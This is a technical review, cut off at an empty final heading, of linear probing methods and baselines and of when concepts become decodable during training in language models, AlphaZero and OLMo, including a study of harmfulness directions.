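The floor is the accuracy a classifier can reach using simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best accuracy possible using the full input. Garg computed floors for several published probes and set the ceiling to 1 where it was unknown.

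Two of these cases have nearly the same raw score. In the first, probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chat model's hidden states scored 0.94 to 0.98. A text classifier that saw only short sequences from the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98, so almost none of the probes' accuracy can be credited to the model. In the second, probes for truth were fitted on statements that compare numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations. They scored 0.97, but the text classifier scored 0.49, so $U$ is 0.94.

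Word cues don't explain every probe's results. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examined probes that identify the relation between two entities and found that only 5.3 to 7.7 per cent of their errors closely followed word cues. This is somewhat reassuring, but a probe can also answer correctly because of a word cue, and counting errors misses those cases.

### Random features

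An untrained network can also make information available that no simple word count contains. The square from the geometric argument shows how. Place its corners at $(\pm1, \pm1)$ and give opposite corners the same label, which is the case that defeats a straight line. Now add two units of the kind found in neural networks:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 - x_2)$$

The sum $u_1 + u_2$ is 2 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and 0 at the other two corners. A linear boundary on $u_1$ and $u_2$ therefore separates the labels, although no linear boundary on $x_1$ and $x_2$ could.

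These two units have weights chosen by hand. Random weights are less efficient, but with enough random units some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth function of the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) conclude in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe can score high on a wide enough network even if the network has learned nothing.

In one simulation, sampled pairs of numbers passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear regression probe on its output recovered the original pairs almost perfectly. A trained network of the same width could do no better, so probe accuracy could not distinguish the trained network from the random one.

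Real models don't seem to reach this limit. The same team used 768 features per image from DINOv3, a vision model, to predict the positions of people and animals in generated scenes. The pretrained model reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88, and an untrained copy reached 0.33. But they had fitted the probe with a fixed penalty on large weights, which puts random features at a disadvantage because the useful signal in them is small. When they tuned the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66. Gains over an untrained baseline will therefore look too large unless the probe is tuned separately for the untrained model.

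The team tested only vision models, but one of Wilam's results fits the argument. In the untrained OpenCoder model, the median probe accuracy was 0.653 on the residual stream, which has 2,240 dimensions, and 0.802 on the 6,144 units inside a feed-forward network. More random features seem to have made the task easier, but the comparison is loose because the second median covers only 31 of the elements.

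Word cues and random features together explain why an untrained model can score far above chance, but the rise from 0.653 to 0.998 required training. Wilam's final scores are so high because the model learned to make these distinctions almost perfectly, and probe accuracy can't reflect any improvement beyond that.

### Equal scores with unequal gains

Two concepts with the same final score may have different untrained baselines. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a clear example when they audited eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote technical drawings as text, listing each line or curve with its coordinates, and removed the annotations that state how the shapes relate.

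The team fitted probes to predict two things. The first was the relation between two shapes, with eight possible answers such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint". The second was whether the constraints on the whole drawing leave some shapes free to move, fix everything exactly, or exceed what is needed. The team scored both by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each answer and averages over the answers.

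The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical:

| Input to the classifier | Relation between two shapes | State of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Raw numbers, linear classifier | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Raw numbers, boosted decision trees | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Hidden states, untrained model | 0.531 | 0.681 |
| Hidden states, pretrained model | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Gain from pretraining | 0.186 | 0.047 |

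The final scores for relations and for the whole drawing differ by 0.011, but pretraining raised the relations score about four times as much. Across the eight models, it added between 0.174 and 0.220 to the score for relations and between 0.041 and 0.051 to the score for the whole drawing. Boosted trees, which can combine the raw numbers in nonlinear ways, came close to the pretrained models on both tasks, so the input already contained the information. Pretraining mainly put the relations into a form that a linear probe could decode. With random weights, a linear probe could already decode most of the state of the whole drawing.

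The untrained model left less room for improvement on the second task. Garg's formula can correct for this if we use the untrained score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. The correction shrinks the contrast between the tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B still gains 40 per cent of the available room for relations, compared with 15 per cent for the whole drawing.

Part of the gain for relations may come from the order in which the text lists the shapes. When Liang and colleagues shuffled that order, the pretrained models' scores fell by 0.107 to 0.129. They were still 0.059 to 0.100 higher than the scores of the untrained models, which had the advantage of the original order.

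The team compared both tasks at the layer where the probe for relations did best, which somewhat favours relations. They also used only one set of random weights for each architecture, and labelled drawings with a simple count that can be wrong when constraints are redundant. These faults could change the exact gains, but probably not a difference of this size in all eight models.

Subtracting the untrained baseline would not make Wilam's scores more useful for comparing the Python elements. When every final score is about 1, the gain is about 1 minus the untrained score, so ranking the elements by gain would only show how badly a random network did on each, which depends largely on the test programs. Gains are more informative when the final scores are not all close to 1, as in the audit.

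The gain in probe accuracy is the score at the last checkpoint minus the score at the first, so it requires only two checkpoints. To be worth the extra probing, onset dates should separate concepts that neither the final score nor the gain separates.

### Concepts that stay below the ceiling

Many concepts never come near a perfect score. *PoolBench* (2026) compared concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Easy concepts, such as register (for instance, how formal a text is), had an AUROC close to 1, while hard syntactic ones stayed close to chance. A nonlinear probe did no better on the hard concepts, so their low scores were not due to the probe being linear. In this comparison, the final score mainly separates the easy concepts from the hard ones and does little to rank the easy ones. Timing couldn't rank the hard concepts either, because they have no onset time to compare.

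The point at which probe accuracy plateaus depends partly on how finely the labels divide the examples. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) measured probe accuracy at successive layers of the trained image classifier ResNet152. Accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, but accuracy on 300 separate classes rose until the end of the network, so only the finer labels still revealed differences between the later layers. The choice of labels matters across checkpoints too, since accuracy for "verb" may level off well before accuracy for the verb's tense and number.

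Even the wording of the labels can affect a probe's score. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe for the state of each square scored 0.74 when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", below Garg's floor of 0.80. With "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but the model evidently encodes it relative to the player whose turn it is, so only the second set matches a direction that a linear probe can find.

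Test sets with misleading words can also lower scores. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for three labels that describe what capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the probes got all three labels right 60.45 per cent of the time, compared with 38.64 per cent for the best text-only classifier. Both scores are low enough to allow comparison. But removing word cues doesn't always lower the probe's score. On the translations, the probes for truth still scored 0.97 even though the text classifier fell to chance.

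Probe accuracy can also level off below the ceiling because the probe was fitted on too few examples. In the emotion study, accuracy rose from 58.7 to 63.6 per cent as the number of fitting examples per emotion grew from 80 to 320. Two concepts with different numbers of labelled examples could therefore end at different scores even if the model encodes them equally well. Final scores can still be a useful comparison for tasks that depend on keeping track of new information in the prompt, such as which name goes with which task, because these tasks leave more room below the ceiling than most.

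## The order in which concepts become decodable

Researchers have tracked the order in which concepts become decodable since 2020, first in small models that fill in masked words, then in a chess program and in larger language models. In most of these studies, properties of single words become decodable before properties that depend on several words or on calculation, some of which never do. The timings are hard to compare across studies because the studies used different kinds of test, and a harder test usually detects a concept later in training.

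### ALBERT and RoBERTa

ALBERT is a variant of BERT that saves memory by using the same weights in every layer. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, chose it because they wanted to store 1,000 checkpoints. Their version had 12 million parameters, and training it for a million steps took eight days and cost about $700.

Chiang and colleagues fitted linear probes for two syntactic tasks (a word's part of speech and a phrase's type) and two semantic ones (whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and who does what to whom in a sentence). On layer 8 of 12, the scores for both syntactic tasks rose steeply over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The score for who does what to whom peaked at about 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. All four curves had similar shapes, so they concluded that syntax and semantics develop together. BERT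 and ELECTRA, two models roughly nine times as large, gave similar curves.

The probes showed hardly any order, but a test of the model's own output showed a clearer one. ALBERT had to reproduce each word of its input, and it learned to do this first for function words such as determiners and prepositions, then for verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly. Word frequency explains some of this. The model learned the words ranked 50th to 99th in frequency sooner than rarer ones, but there was no clear difference between words ranked around 300th and around 1,550th. The team divided each word class's curve by its final value, so the order shows how soon each class approached that value.

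Liu and colleagues ran many more tests on their copy of RoBERTa. For each test, they recorded how much of the training run the model took to reach 97 per cent of its best score across all checkpoints.

| Tests | Example of what they test | Measured from | Share of training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Parts of speech, names, links between words | Linear probes | 20% |
| BLiMP | Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | Model's output | 36% |
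| LAMA | Facts and commonsense, by filling in a missing word | Model's output | Mostly over half |
| CAT | Sensible against senseless sentences | Model's output | Mostly over half |
| oLMpics | Comparing sizes, combining categories | Model's output | No stable improvement on many tests |

The reasoning results were erratic. RoBERTa stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects. When it had to choose between words such as "never" and "always" in sentences like "A chicken [blank] has horns", it scored best with its random initial weights. On a test of negation and antonyms, its score rose, fell and rose again. It made some progress at naming a category that covers two things, such as a ferry and a floatplane.

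Only the first row of the table shows when concepts became decodable. The other rows show when the model's behaviour improved, so the well-known order of grammar, then facts, then reasoning combines dates from probes with dates from behaviour. However, BLiMP tests grammar from the model's output alone, and its date still comes before most of the dates for facts. The early date for grammar is therefore not just a result of using probes for grammar and outputs for everything else.

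The 97 per cent rule is also stricter for some tests than for others. On BLiMP, which offers a choice between two sentences, an untrained model scores about 50 per cent. If its best score is 90, it has to reach 87.3, which is 93 per cent of the rise from 50 to 90. On LAMA the model picks one word from its whole vocabulary, so it starts near zero and has to complete almost 97 per cent of the rise. This favours BLiMP over LAMA, but it can't explain why CAT also came late, since CAT is multiple-choice too.

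The order held when Liu and colleagues trained further models on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and on 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text, and grammar became decodable first every time. The choice of text affected factual knowledge most. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared finished models trained on different amounts of text. About 10 million words were enough for 90 per cent of the improvement on syntactic probes, while commonsense knowledge needed far more.

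Chiang and colleagues concluded that linguistic and world knowledge do not generally improve with further training. For example, ALBERT correctly completed "Hamburg airport is named after" at step 200,000 but not at steps 100,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000. Liu and colleagues later found that several kinds of factual and commonsense knowledge did keep improving. They noted that the ALBERT study had used only part of one collection of facts, on which RoBERTa's performance also levelled off early. Both findings can be true, since a model can lose individual facts while the total number it knows grows.

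Later work has also found that models learn grammar early in training. The result for reasoning is much weaker evidence about current models, because this RoBERTa had only 125 million parameters. A test that such a small model never passes can't show when a larger one would pass it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these to choose a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed this network for human chess concepts throughout a training run of a million steps. AlphaZero suits this method well because it was trained on no human games, so it could not have learned the concepts from people, and because a computer can label any chess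 position automatically.

Most of the labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up separate scores for features such as king safety, threats and mobility. The team also wrote 116 concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They used the same positions, taken from 100,000 human games, at every checkpoint.

Each of the network's 20 layers outputs 16,384 numbers per position. To limit overfitting, the team fitted sparse linear probes, which have a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to zero. For a numerical concept, the probe minimises

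$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top h_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

where $h_n$ is the layer's output for position $n$, $c_n$ is the concept's value and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The team scored numerical concepts by $R^2$ and yes-or-no concepts by $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to random target numbers.

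The simplest concepts, such as the number of pieces each side has, were decodable from every layer at every checkpoint because a probe could compute them from the raw board. Many other concepts started to become more decodable at around step 32,000. Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its separate features, was barely decodable early in training. The probe's $R^2$ for this score began to rise substantially only after step 16,000, exceeded 0.75 after 10 layers from step 64,000, and levelled off at step 128,000. AlphaZero's learning rate dropped to a tenth of its initial value at step 100,000, which may partly explain the plateau.

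A few concepts never became decodable, and many of these concerned pawns. This may be because of the probe's sparsity penalty. The board has more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe needs more nonzero weights to track them, which the penalty discourages.

The penalty also affected when concepts became decodable. Each side's piece count was decodable from the start, but the difference between the two counts became decodable only after training. A linear probe that can compute both counts could also subtract one from the other, but this takes more weights, which the penalty discourages. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network encodes the difference compactly, in a small part of its later layers. The information was linearly decodable from the raw board all along, so the onset here shows when the network gathered it into a few units.

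An imperfect probe score can also mean that the network evaluates something differently from the person who wrote the label. The team looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such exchanges separately, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for them. AlphaZero's network, however, has to look ahead a little.

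The team compared these dates with AlphaZero's play. Its choice of opening moves changed quickly in the same period that many concepts became more decodable. They also used the concepts to predict the network's expected result for each position. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important relatively late. This second analysis uses the network's output rather than its hidden states, so it is fairly independent evidence that AlphaZero started using simple concepts before subtle ones. Neither analysis shows that the play changed because concepts became decodable, since both changes could result from the same general improvement.

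A second AlphaZero training run gave very similar curves, which makes this the best-supported case of a stable order, although the evidence covers only one architecture and one game.

### Word categories in Pythia

Pythia's early checkpoints let researchers date when concepts become decodable much more precisely than ALBERT's or RoBERTa's do. He and colleagues probed for 35 word categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the median balanced accuracy over the categories rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 at the end of training. The onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000, with 19 at step 256. For 33 categories, the largest gain in accuracy also fell within this interval.

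These dates come from the rows of the unembedding matrix, so they don't show when a probe could have decoded the same categories from hidden states.

The study also provides little evidence about which category emerged first. The team probed only four checkpoints in the interval, at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, so each of the 35 categories could be dated only to one of those steps. It does show that nearly all of them emerged together, within the first 0.7 per cent of training.

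Some of the earliest onsets may not reflect meaning. He and colleagues fitted another classifier to surface features of each token, such as its frequency, its length and whether it starts with a space. The median score of the real probes exceeded this classifier's only from step 512 onwards, so surface features could still account for a typical score at step 256, where more than half of the onsets fall. They also compared each category with random sets of tokens that had similar surface features, and with labels shuffled among similar tokens. By step 512, 33 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both controls, which makes that step a safer onset date for most categories. All 35 did so by step 1,000.

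Different spellings of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", were another possible problem. In the original split, 37 per cent of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the fitting set. When the team kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841, but the median onset stayed at step 256. One category, nouns for relations, never became decodable under this split. It had only 24 tokens from 14 words, so the probe's earlier success had come from recognising variants.

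The billion-parameter Pythia model gave a similar result, with a median onset at step 512 and a range from step 128 to step 2,000. The median is one checkpoint later than in the smaller model, a difference too small to interpret. The team didn't run the surface-feature and random-token controls on this model, so the replication covers only the raw scores.

The same paper reports that a grammatical property became decodable early in training. A probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model classified the subject of phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" as singular or plural. It used the hidden state at the last word, so the model had to carry the information over from "keys". The probe was close to its best score by step 512, after about a billion tokens. RoBERTa's linguistic probes needed roughly 25 billion tokens to reach 97 per cent of their best score, but they labelled ordinary annotated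 text, which is much harder than classifying a few fixed sentence patterns.

### Concepts that become less decodable

A concept can stop being decodable later in training, so its onset date alone can be misleading. The clearest example comes from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a six-layer transformer on the movements of an agent in a small grid world, where the agent had to visit coloured squares in a set order while avoiding walls. The model received the grid and the agent's past moves as input and was trained to predict the next move. The data contained no labels for which squares the agent was heading for.

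The team then fitted linear probes to predict the agent's current subgoal, which was one of four pairs of coloured squares. They probed the model's input and each of its six layers at five checkpoints, from step 16,000 to step 256,000, and averaged the results over 10 separately trained models. Accuracy was about 30 per cent in the early layers, little better than guessing, and jumped to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network. Accuracy couldn't have come close to 100 per cent, because the agent's first few moves often don't reveal where it is going.

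Near the output layer, the probes did worse on models trained for more than 100,000 steps, even though the models had not become worse. The team also trained small linear controllers, which modify the hidden states in the middle of the network to make the agent pursue a chosen subgoal. These controllers generally did better on new and longer tasks when the model had been trained for longer. So the information about subgoals became more useful in the middle of the network while it became harder to decode near the output layer.

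One likely explanation is that the last layer only has to produce the next move. Once the middle layers have computed the direction, the final hidden state no longer needs to contain the destination. McGrath and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for AlphaZero. In well-trained networks, threats and differences in material were most decodable in an early layer and much less so in later ones. For material imbalance, an engine score that depends on the combination of pieces, the decline in later layers appeared after 100,000 training steps. They propose that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or encodes it in a way that a linear probe can't decode.

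Language models show milder declines. In ALBERT, the scores of layers near the output rose above those of other layers and then fell, and this drop was especially clear in ELECTRA. In all three kinds of network, decodability fell mainly in the later layers, so a curve from the last layer alone can exaggerate the loss, and an average over layers can hide it. Recording only when a score first crosses a threshold misses the loss entirely.

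### How probe difficulty could produce the same order

Some evidence suggests that word-level information emerges before structure, but the results are mixed. ALBERT learned to reproduce function words before rarer kinds of word, piece counts became decodable from AlphaZero before evaluations of whole positions, and Reblitz-Richardson's probes detected moral words and sentiment in OLMo 2 before grammar. But probes for syntax and semantics in ALBERT improved together. The dates for Pythia's word categories and for subject number come from different models and kinds of vector, so they don't show which came first. The claim that structure precedes reasoning depends mostly on RoBERTa's outputs.

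Some delay would appear even if the model learned nothing new about structure. Suppose that a model encodes the number of a noun and the number of a verb, that each is correct with probability $q$, and that the errors are independent. Suppose also that the model compares the two perfectly from the start of training and encodes the answer in a form that a linear probe can decode. The answer is right if both numbers are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy is

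$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

When $q$ reaches 0.70, $a$ is only 0.58, and $a$ doesn't reach 0.70 until $q$ is about 0.82. Agreement would therefore cross a threshold of 0.70 later than number, but the delay would not mark a separate stage of learning, because the model's ability to compare the two words' number never changed.

The choice of probe can also change the order. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues replaced their linear probes with small nonlinear networks, which scored far higher even on an untrained RoBERTa. In some cases, they scored almost as high there as at any later checkpoint. With such probes, some linguistic concepts would have appeared decodable from step 0. A late date from a linear probe may therefore mean only that the model took a long time to represent the information in linear form.

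A task that sounds hard does not always get a late date. He et al. used short stories in which one person gives something to another, and fitted a probe to predict whether the recipient was the first or second person named. This seems to require following the story, but the probe scored 0.928 on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with random weights. A fixed threshold of 0.70 would have dated the concept to step 0, before subject number and every word category.

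Differences in difficulty don't always produce an order, however. Chiang and colleagues had about 2.1 million examples with 48 labels for the part-of-speech probe, but only 599,000 examples with 66 labels for the semantic-role probe. The two probes' curves still rose at about the same time.

The studies that tested their concepts most uniformly found the least order. Chiang and colleagues used one type of linear probe on one annotated collection of text, and He and colleagues applied the same probe and the same onset rule to all 35 categories. In both studies, most concepts became decodable at almost the same time. The clearest order, in RoBERTa, came from tests that differed in chance level, number of possible answers and whether they used a probe at all. He and colleagues' categories are all properties of single words, so we would expect them to become decodable at similar times. Still,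 the comparison suggests that a good part of the reported order comes from the tests. Separating the effect of the tests from differences between the concepts would require probes for word-level and structural concepts with equal numbers of labels and examples, similar untrained baselines and similar lexical floors, all fitted to the same checkpoints.

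## Does timing separate concepts better than final accuracy?

Onset dates separate two concepts only if the gap between the dates is larger than the variation between repeated measurements of a single concept, and if it comes from the concepts rather than the sentences chosen to test them. A gap in final accuracy must meet the same two conditions, so timing separates concepts better only where the gap in onset dates meets them and the gap in final accuracy doesn't.

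A simple ratio makes the comparison concrete. Suppose that researchers date concepts A and B several times each, for example on different splits of the data. Write each date $t$ as $d = \log_2 t$, so that a doubling of training time counts as 1. Then

$$R = \frac{|\bar d_A - \bar d_B|}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}$$

where $\bar d$ is a concept's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. If the dates vary in a roughly bell-shaped way, measuring both concepts once more would reverse their order 38 per cent of the time at $R = 0.3$, 16 per cent at $R = 1$ and 2 per cent at $R = 2$. The same formula works for final accuracy, with the score in place of $d$.

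### Four probes on OLMo 2

Reblitz-Richardson makes the most direct comparison, applying four probes to the same 37 checkpoints of the billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Each probe has to tell apart the two sentences in nearly identical pairs.

| Probe | What differs within a pair | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | One loaded word ("betrayed", "greeted") | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
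| Sentiment | One adjective ("excellent", "terrible") | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | Mild words that matter only in context | 5,000 (4,000 to 7,000 across splits) | 0.709 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | Word order, agreement or auxiliary verbs | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

His series ends at step 36,000. By then the model had processed about 76 billion tokens, less than 4 per cent of the roughly 2.2 trillion in its full run, so these scores come from a plateau early in training, not from the finished model.

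The plateau scores divide the four probes into two pairs, one near 0.97 and the other near 0.77. The onsets give the same pairs, but less clearly. Reblitz-Richardson repeated only the compositional probe on other splits, so estimating $R$ for any two probes requires assuming that both vary as much as the compositional probe. Under this assumption, $R$ for sentiment against compositional moral content is about 2 for the onsets and about 5 for the plateau scores.

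Neither onset nor plateau score separates compositional moral content from syntax. The compositional onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 fall on both sides of syntax's 6,000, which gives an $R$ of about 0.3. The plateau scores differ by 0.005, which is less than the compositional score's standard deviation of 0.030 across splits.

These onsets vary so much because the curve is shallow where it crosses the threshold. A small error in accuracy, $\Delta A$, shifts the date by roughly

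$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\Delta A}{\text{slope of the curve}}$$

If a probe gains 0.01 per 1,000 steps as it nears the 0.70 threshold, an error of 0.025 moves its onset by 2,500 steps. The compositional probe's standard deviation at step 5,000 was 0.025. Small errors usually shift the onset this way when a probe levels off only slightly above the threshold, so the concepts with the lowest plateaus also tend to have the least reliable onset estimates.

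Timing is more likely to separate moral words from sentiment. Their plateau scores differ by 0.016, which is about one standard error for a hundred test sentences, while their onsets differ by a factor of two. Both curves are steep at the threshold, so the onsets might well change little on new splits. But each onset comes from one split and one fit, and the two fall on neighbouring checkpoints.

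Reblitz-Richardson also compares the shapes of the curves. Accuracy on moral words and sentiment rises steeply and then flattens, while accuracy on compositional content and syntax takes 3,000 to 5,000 steps to pass the threshold region. He suggests that a model can learn word-level regularities quickly but needs longer for regularities that combine several words. This is plausible, but grouping the probes by curve shape gives the same two pairs as grouping them by plateau score.

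The low plateaus may come from the probing method rather than the model. Reblitz-Richardson points out that averaging the hidden states over a sentence might limit any linear probe to an accuracy of about 0.77 on such tasks, however well the model encodes the concepts. He proposes repeating the comparison on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If compositional accuracy rises with size, the smaller model was the limit. If the averaging is the limit, it has also delayed the onsets, because a curve with a lower ceiling reaches 0.70 later.

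### Word cues and the order of onset

The four probes' onsets come in the same order as their lexical floors. There are 24 ways to order four probes, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The match depends on averaging over the four splits, since compositional content comes after syntax on two of them. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the problem and doesn't base his main claim on the order.

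At onset, the probes for moral words and sentiment were both less accurate than a classifier with no access to the model. The probe for moral words crossed the threshold at 0.760, while word counts alone reach 0.86. The sentiment probe crossed at 0.790, below its baseline of 0.80.

The 0.70 threshold lies between the floors of the two pairs. A probe for moral words or sentiment can reach it with word cues alone, but a probe for compositional content or syntax cannot. That difference alone could produce an early pair and a late pair, even if the model acquired all four concepts at the same time.

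The order of onset changes if each concept's threshold is set 0.10 above its floor. Syntax would then need a score of 0.69, which it reached by step 6,000 at the latest. Compositional content would need 0.73, and its average was still 0.709 at step 5,000. Moral words would need 0.96, which the probe only just reached at the end of the series, so their onset could move from earliest to latest.

Such a threshold is hard to reach for probes whose floor is already close to a perfect score. A threshold halfway between the floor and a perfect score avoids this problem, but probes for compositional content and syntax never reach it, so it can't be used to date when those concepts become decodable.

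### Transfer between sentence constructions

Reblitz-Richardson tested one of the four concepts in a way that largely avoids the objection about word cues. His 200 compositional pairs use four constructions, with 50 pairs each:

- Motive: someone invites a new colleague to lunch to make her feel "welcome" or "unwelcome".
- Target: someone gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger.
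- Consequence: someone keeps a secret to keep his sister "safe" or "hurt".
- Role: a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

The main verb stays the same within each pair, and he excluded 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder". A classifier using word counts still reaches 0.63, because whichever word he swaps becomes a cue.

He therefore fitted a probe to three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the swapped words. On the finished model, the probe averaged 0.848 across the four choices of test construction, nearly as high as the 0.858 it reached when the fitting data included all four. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, averaged 0.598 on the same test.

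He also ran the transfer test at all 37 early checkpoints. The score was 0.55 with random weights, 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000. It levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000 and was 0.83 at step 36,000. The pairs about roles, which are the hardest to sort by words, followed the same curve. So the probe's success on these sentences depends on training, with most of the improvement between steps 2,000 and 9,000.

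The transfer score passed 0.70 by step 3,000, whereas the original test put the onset for the same sentences at step 5,000. This difference is larger than the gap between compositional content and syntax. A likely reason is that the original onset averages over all 16 layers, although the information is easiest to decode in layers 8 to 10.

A probe could pass the transfer test by detecting unpleasant words, without combining the meanings of different words. The immoral sentence often contains the more unpleasant word of the pair, such as "hurt", "guilty" or "unwelcome". A bag-of-words classifier treats these words as unrelated, but a trained model gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, so a probe for unpleasant words could transfer between constructions. The transfer score first rises clearly above the bag-of-words score at step 2,000, which is also the onset for sentiment.

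Unpleasantness can't fully explain the probe's scores, because "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but appears in the moral sentence, and the probe scored at least 0.80 on every construction. Fitting the same classifier to the model's context-free word vectors would show how much unpleasantness contributes.

The transfer test dates only one concept, so it can't establish the order in which concepts become decodable. Sentiment and syntax would need similar tests. For example, the syntax probe could be fitted to errors in word order and tested on errors in agreement.

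### Six moral categories on sixteen sentences

The moral-word sentences cover six categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate probe for each category, and all six reached 100 per cent accuracy by step 3,000. Because final accuracy is the same for all six, only timing could separate them.

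Authority first reached 100 per cent at step 1,000, care and fairness at step 2,000, and the other three at step 3,000. Each score is the best of 16 layers on 16 test sentences. A probe with a true accuracy of 95 per cent classifies all 16 correctly 44 per cent of the time, so the date of the first perfect score depends heavily on luck. Care fell back to 93.8 per cent at step 3,000, and liberty fell from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but each drop represents only one more misclassified sentence.

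A larger test might do better. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 95 per cent from 87.5 per cent takes roughly 110 test sentences per category. Reblitz-Richardson used 40 of the 200 pairs per category in his full dataset.

Even with more sentences, the scores would still depend on what the sentences say. In an earlier version of the dataset, the scores for liberty were unstable until he removed supposedly neutral sentences that had moral content.

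### Harmful requests in OLMo 3

It was just as hard to tell when seven related concepts became decodable in a larger model. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, followed harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, from random weights to the final chat model. The report is exploratory and unreviewed. The first version's page on the forum LessWrong has an automated rejection notice that cites a rule against text written with the help of language models. A revised version appeared there in June 2026.

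The seven categories are discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each one, the team took 1,000 harmful prompts from a public collection and 1,000 harmless prompts from another. At every checkpoint they averaged the hidden states of each group at layer 15 and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v_t = \mu_t^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_t^{\text{harmless}}$$

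The vector $v_t$ works as a simple linear probe. A new prompt with hidden state $h$ gets the score $v_t^\top h$, and the team used AUROC to measure how well these scores separate the two groups. They recomputed $v_t$ at each checkpoint, so this is a refitted probe.

The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, and the seven curves largely overlapped from then on. With a fixed threshold of 0.70, every category would count as decodable at the first checkpoint. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* attributes the early scores mainly to vocabulary, since a few distinctive words can separate the two collections even in an untrained model.

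To test this, the team had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. Early scores then fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, and scores fluctuated sharply at several later checkpoints. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, even when the probed model had random weights.

If the series had started at the first trained checkpoint, these curves would have suggested that the model learns about violence and privacy first. The untrained baseline rules this out because a model with random weights has learned nothing, so some cue in these two categories must have survived the rewording.

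The team also tried prompts from published benchmarks in which each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same structure. The untrained model scored near chance on these, and the AUROC rose over training roughly as expected. When the harmless counterparts also differed in phrasing and sentence structure, early scores were high again. Sentence form can therefore be as much of a shortcut as vocabulary. The better-controlled prompts cover only harm in general, so they can't be used to order the seven categories.

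Even with suitable prompts, the harm categories may not emerge in any particular order. The team measured how far the average hidden state of each group of prompts moved between neighbouring checkpoints. The largest movements came at the same checkpoints for all seven categories and for the harmless prompts, so they aren't specific to harm. A date taken from such a curve would probably mark a reorganisation of the whole network.

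The angles between the directions separated the categories better than accuracy or timing did. The directions for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the direction for harm in general, while those for privacy and, to a lesser extent, hate speech stayed further away. These differences formed within the first few thousand steps and were still visible in the final model, so a researcher could find them without earlier checkpoints. Part of the pattern was already present with random weights, so the angles may also reflect the wording of the prompts. A high AUROC early in training also did not show that the model used a direction, because directions from the earliest checkpoints did not reliably steer the final model.

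### Frequency in the training data

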